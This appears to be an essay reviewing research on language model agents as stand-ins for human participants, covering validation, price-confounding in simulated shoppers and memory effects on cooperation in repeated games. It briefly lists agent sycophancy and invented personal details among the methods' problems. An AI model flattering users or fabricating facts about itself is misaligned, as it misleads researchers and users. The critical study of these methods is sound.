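Some researchers use language model agents in place of human participants. They give each agent a *persona*, a description of the person it should imitate, and have it answer a survey, play an economic game or live among other agents in a simulated town. They then draw conclusions about people from the results. Businesses do this too. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) lists about ten firms that offer simulated customers or similar services.

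An influential early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park, O'Brien and colleagues filled a game world resembling The Sims with agents. Each agent kept a record of its experiences, wrote reflections on them, and retrieved a few relevant entries before it acted. The researchers interviewed the agents about their memories and plans, and crowd-workers rated how believable the answers were. Believability is a sensible goal for a game character, but a believable agent may still behave differently from the people a researcher wants to study.

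### How closely agents match people

Comparisons with human data have given mixed results. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the outcomes of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. According to Gui and Toubia, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, but the predicted effects were systematically too large. Toubia and colleagues (2025) simulated 11 experiments from behavioural economics. Their agents predicted individual people's answers well but reproduced only about half of the effects the experiments had found. This could happen if a model captures stable differences between people, such as who is thrifty, but not how people respond to a change.

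More information about each person seems to help. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that gave each of 1,052 agents the transcript of a long interview with a different person. The agents predicted these people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. For example, if people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the agents would get 68 per cent right.

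Agents' choices also tend to vary less than people's. In one game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus 20 if the request is exactly one less than the opponent's. Models tested in 2024 nearly always asked for 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17.

People and models may perform equally well but use different methods. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times, then names the one that favours red. People succeeded in about 61 per cent of games, as did the best models. Several models drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people, but all of them were worse at choosing which button to try. Part of that gap may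 come from invalid choices, which the models could make but the human players could not because their screen prevented it.

### Forecasts and mechanisms

Social scientists often build simulations to learn which mechanism produces an outcome, so they need to know why the agents act as they do. A supermarket that only wants to forecast sales, by contrast, can use a model it doesn't understand as long as the forecasts remain accurate.

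In a conventional *agent-based model*, the researcher writes the agents' rules herself. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from the early 1970s, each agent moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. The researcher can lower the share of similar neighbours that agents demand and run the model again. If the groups now stay mixed, the original demand caused the separation in the model. Real cities may still be segregated for other reasons. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

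With language model agents, even the cause inside the simulation is hard to identify. Groups in simulated neighbourhoods might separate because the personas include a preference for similar neighbours, because the model's training data described segregated cities, or because the setup resembles Schelling's model and the language model is reproducing its famous result. Deleting the preference from the personas tests only the first explanation. If the groups still separate, the cause is probably something the model learned in training, which the researcher can't read or change the way she could a rule.

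### Whether a simulation resembles the world

Larooij and Törnberg consider the central difficulty to be validation, which means checking that a simulation represents the real world well enough for its purpose. They reviewed 35 studies that simulated social behaviour with interacting language model agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed realistic. Most of the studies ran their simulation only once, although a second run could have ended differently.

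A comparison with real data validates a simulation only if it covers the features that matter to the experiment. Suppose researchers simulate a social network to test a new way of ranking posts, and show that the agents' posts read like real ones. The effect of the ranking depends mostly on which posts users see, when they reply and to whom, and the simulation could still get all of that wrong. It would then lack what Larooij and Törnberg call *operational validity*, which means that a model is accurate in the respects its purpose requires.

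Larooij and Törnberg describe two ways older simulations achieved it. Some were realistic and carefully calibrated against data. Others, like Schelling's, were so simple that anyone could see how the rules led to the result. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that either approach will work for language model agents, which are hard to calibrate and far from simple. But they see promise in using these agents to study how stories and shared meanings shape a society, which simple rules capture badly.

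Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic. They identify five problems: agents vary too little, misrepresent some groups, are sycophantic, reach human-like answers by non-human means, and may fail in untested situations. They consider all five tractable and suggest remedies such as richer descriptions of each person and further training on data from human experiments.

Their optimism is most convincing for problems that researchers can measure by comparing answers. For example, researchers can detect too little variety by collecting human responses to the same question. The fourth problem, which they call *alienness*, is harder. They cite research on personality tests in which models reproduced the broad human patterns but not the answers to individual questions. They suggest, among other things, reassessing the problem as methods for studying models' internal workings improve. But those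 methods can't yet fully explain why a web agent invents a button, so they are unlikely to show soon that a simulated voter makes decisions the way a real one does.

### A new price in an imaginary shop

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the price of a 12-pack of Coca-Cola affects sales. She could show different people different prices at random, so that nothing else differs systematically between the groups. To simulate this with a language model, she might write a prompt for each price and keep every other word the same. But the shop in the prompt doesn't exist, so the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and it can use the price as a clue.

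Gui and Toubia tested this with GPT-4o mini and 40 supermarket products, at prices from zero to twice the regular price. When they raised a product's price and asked the model to fill in missing details, it gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. They also asked about 1,000 people whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price. As the price rose, fewer people said they would buy. The simulated customers bought most at middling prices and less at low ones, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

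The Coca-Cola regularly cost $8.26. If a prompt sets the price at $4.13 and the model assumes that the rival cola is also cheap and that the cans will soon expire, half price no longer looks like a bargain. This could explain the low sales at low prices, although the details the model gives when asked to fill in what's missing don't prove that it used those same details when it decided whether to buy.

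Gui and Toubia trace the problem to a prompt that could be asking either of two questions:

*P*(buy | do(price = $4.13)): how likely is a purchase if somebody sets the price to $4.13?

*P*(buy | price = $4.13): how likely is a purchase in shops where the price happens to be $4.13?

In the second case, the price carries information about the shop. When the correct answers differ, no model can get both right from the same prompt, so a more capable model wouldn't solve the problem.

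Putting the missing details in the prompt, the obvious solution, can make the simulated customers pay too much attention to them. When the prompt stated that a competing product cost $8.26, the customers bought Coca-Cola at any price up to $8.26 and never above it, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competing price. In another test, Gui and Toubia described each customer with 14 demographic facts, and the predicted chance of a purchase was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a measure of how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points, but the error rose back to about 20 points as they added more traits.

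As a remedy, the researchers explain the experiment in the prompt. They tell the model that the price is chosen at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. The table shows the average error in percentage points. For the trained models, the researchers either hid or explained the experiment in both training and testing, and tested each model on kinds of product that weren't in its survey training data.

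| GPT-4o mini | Experiment hidden | Experiment explained |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Trained on people's survey answers | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Trained on survey answers and unrelated Amazon data | 23.3 | 12.0 |

The explanation helped in every case, and it nearly cancelled the harm from the unrelated data. But training on human answers helped much more. Without that training, the model with the hidden experiment did worse than a rule that always predicts a 50 per cent chance of a purchase, which can never be off by more than 50 points.

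The two prompts also give the model different roles, a customer in the first and an expert in predicting customers in the second. Anthis and colleagues recommend that change by itself as a way to reduce sycophancy, so it may account for some of the improvement. A third prompt that kept the expert role but left out the randomisation would show how much. In the expert role, the model also forecasts what customers will do instead of standing in for one, which is more useful to a supermarket than to a psychologist who wants a substitute for a human participant.

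The same inferences cause less trouble when the experiment is about the agent. If an investigator changes "dose_mg" back to "dose" in the drug-trial run, whatever the model infers from the new heading is part of the heading's effect on the agent. But the price experiment is about shoppers, and changing a price tag in a real shop doesn't change the expiry date.

### Replacing what agents remember

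*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigated why agents stop cooperating by varying how many past rounds of a game they could read, from none to 80. Two or three copies of a model played the same game for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt told them there was a 99 per cent chance of another round. In the Trust Game, each player receives 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, but a player can gain more by defecting while the other cooperates.

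They tested seven models on four games and report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. The declines varied in size. In the Trust Game, increasing the history from 2 to 80 remembered rounds lowered Mistral-7B's cooperation from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B's from 50.8 to 6.9 per cent.

Either the length of the history or its content could have been responsible. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table shows how often the agents cooperated in the Trust Game.

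| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |

The first and last columns use histories of the same length, so the content must have caused the difference. The middle column suggests that the invented rounds did more than hide past defections. When Llama-3.3-70B could read only two real rounds, it cooperated about half the time, and adding 78 rounds of invented cooperation nearly doubled that. The agents may have continued the pattern in the history they read, much as models in the adding task made more mistakes after reading a record full of mistakes.

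Liu and colleagues also told the agents to act without writing reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated in every round of the Trust Game, even when it could remember 80 rounds. The researchers conclude that written reasoning can worsen the effect of a long memory. But an agent that always cooperates never builds up a history of defections, so this test changed the history as well as the reasoning. Giving the non-reasoning agents a history from a reasoning run would separate the two effects. The result also varies between models. Gemma-3-12B earned about 4.1 points a round without reasoning and 6.3 with it, so reasoning seems to have helped that model cooperate.

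The replacement experiment is good evidence about what these agents respond to. Liu and colleagues go further, writing that the agents' behaviour "closely mirrors" that of people. They cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2021) in which people also cooperated less when they had too much memory of past rounds. They attribute this to past noise overwhelming the players and to grudges. But when Liu and colleagues counted words in the agents' reasoning, they found that cooperative words became rarer as the history grew, while defensive words such as "betray" stayed about as common. So the agents may have stopped cooperating for a different reason.

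The agents also reread an exact transcript before every move, whereas people remember a rough summary. A fairer comparison would be to give human players a written record, falsify most of it in the same way, and check whether they cooperate more. If they did, the content of the record would affect how both people and agents play, though perhaps through different processes.

### Invented lives and stated motives

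A persona of a few lines omits most details of a person's life, so the agent may make them up. Suppose a researcher tells an agent that it is a 52-year-old nurse from Ohio and asks why it opposes a new sales tax. The agent answers that a similar tax closed its brother's shop. The persona doesn't mention a brother, and the nurse is fictional, so nobody can check the answer. If the researcher is collecting reasons for opposing the tax, she may record "harm to a family business" as a finding about voters.

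People also misremember and misreport their motives, but their mistakes are at least evidence about people. The invented brother reflects what the model tends to write about nurses from Ohio, which may be a stereotype. If the agent has a memory, the brother may also influence its later answers, as the milligram assumption did in the drug trial. Larooij and Törnberg warn that agents may "recall" events they never experienced. A researcher can reduce the risk by using details from real people and discarding any stated reason that depends on a fact missing from the persona.

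*The Memory Curse* uses stated motives on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues analysed more than 378,000 pieces of reasoning and compared how often they contained forward-looking terms, such as "future", and wary ones, such as "risk". When agents remembered 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50 per cent of the total in the combinations where cooperation survived and 34 per cent in the others. Written reasons can leave out what produced a choice, so these counts don't establish why the agents cooperated. The list of forward-looking terms also includes "maintain cooperat" and "continue cooperat", which a cooperating agent is likely to write whatever the cause of its cooperation.

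Liu and colleagues recognised that word counts show only a correlation, so they trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from one game. With 80 rounds in memory, its cooperation rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the word counts, but 98 per cent of the reasoning they selected for its style ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. They acknowledge that their method reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Training another copy on cooperative examples that never mention the future would be a useful comparison.

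### Uses that survive the objections

Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false alarms. Suppose a health service has 20 versions of a reminder letter and can afford to test five on patients. Simulated patients could help it choose the five. If the simulation ranks them badly, the service may miss a good letter, but it won't adopt a useless one as long as the decision rests on the patients' responses. But it shouldn't use the simulation to decide how many patients to recruit. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if the simulated effect is twice the real one, the study will need four times as many patients as planned.

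Forecasting can also work without an explanation if someone has checked the forecasts against people in similar situations. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) distinguishes simulations that replicate known findings from those that explore new social phenomena, often with no human data for comparison. Successful replication gives only limited support to exploratory simulations, because the known findings may have been in the model's training data. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists validating artificial experiments and measuring the uncertainty of their results among the open problems in causal inference.

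A simulation that matches people's behavior can suggest a mechanism behind it, but the match alone isn't enough to support a claim about why people behave as they do. Researchers then have to change the proposed cause in an experiment with people.

These objections don't apply when the agents themselves are the subject of the experiment. If a company plans to let purchasing agents negotiate with the same suppliers' agents for months, it should know that a long record of past disputes might make them less cooperative. It can test this by editing the record, and it doesn't matter whether people would react the same way.
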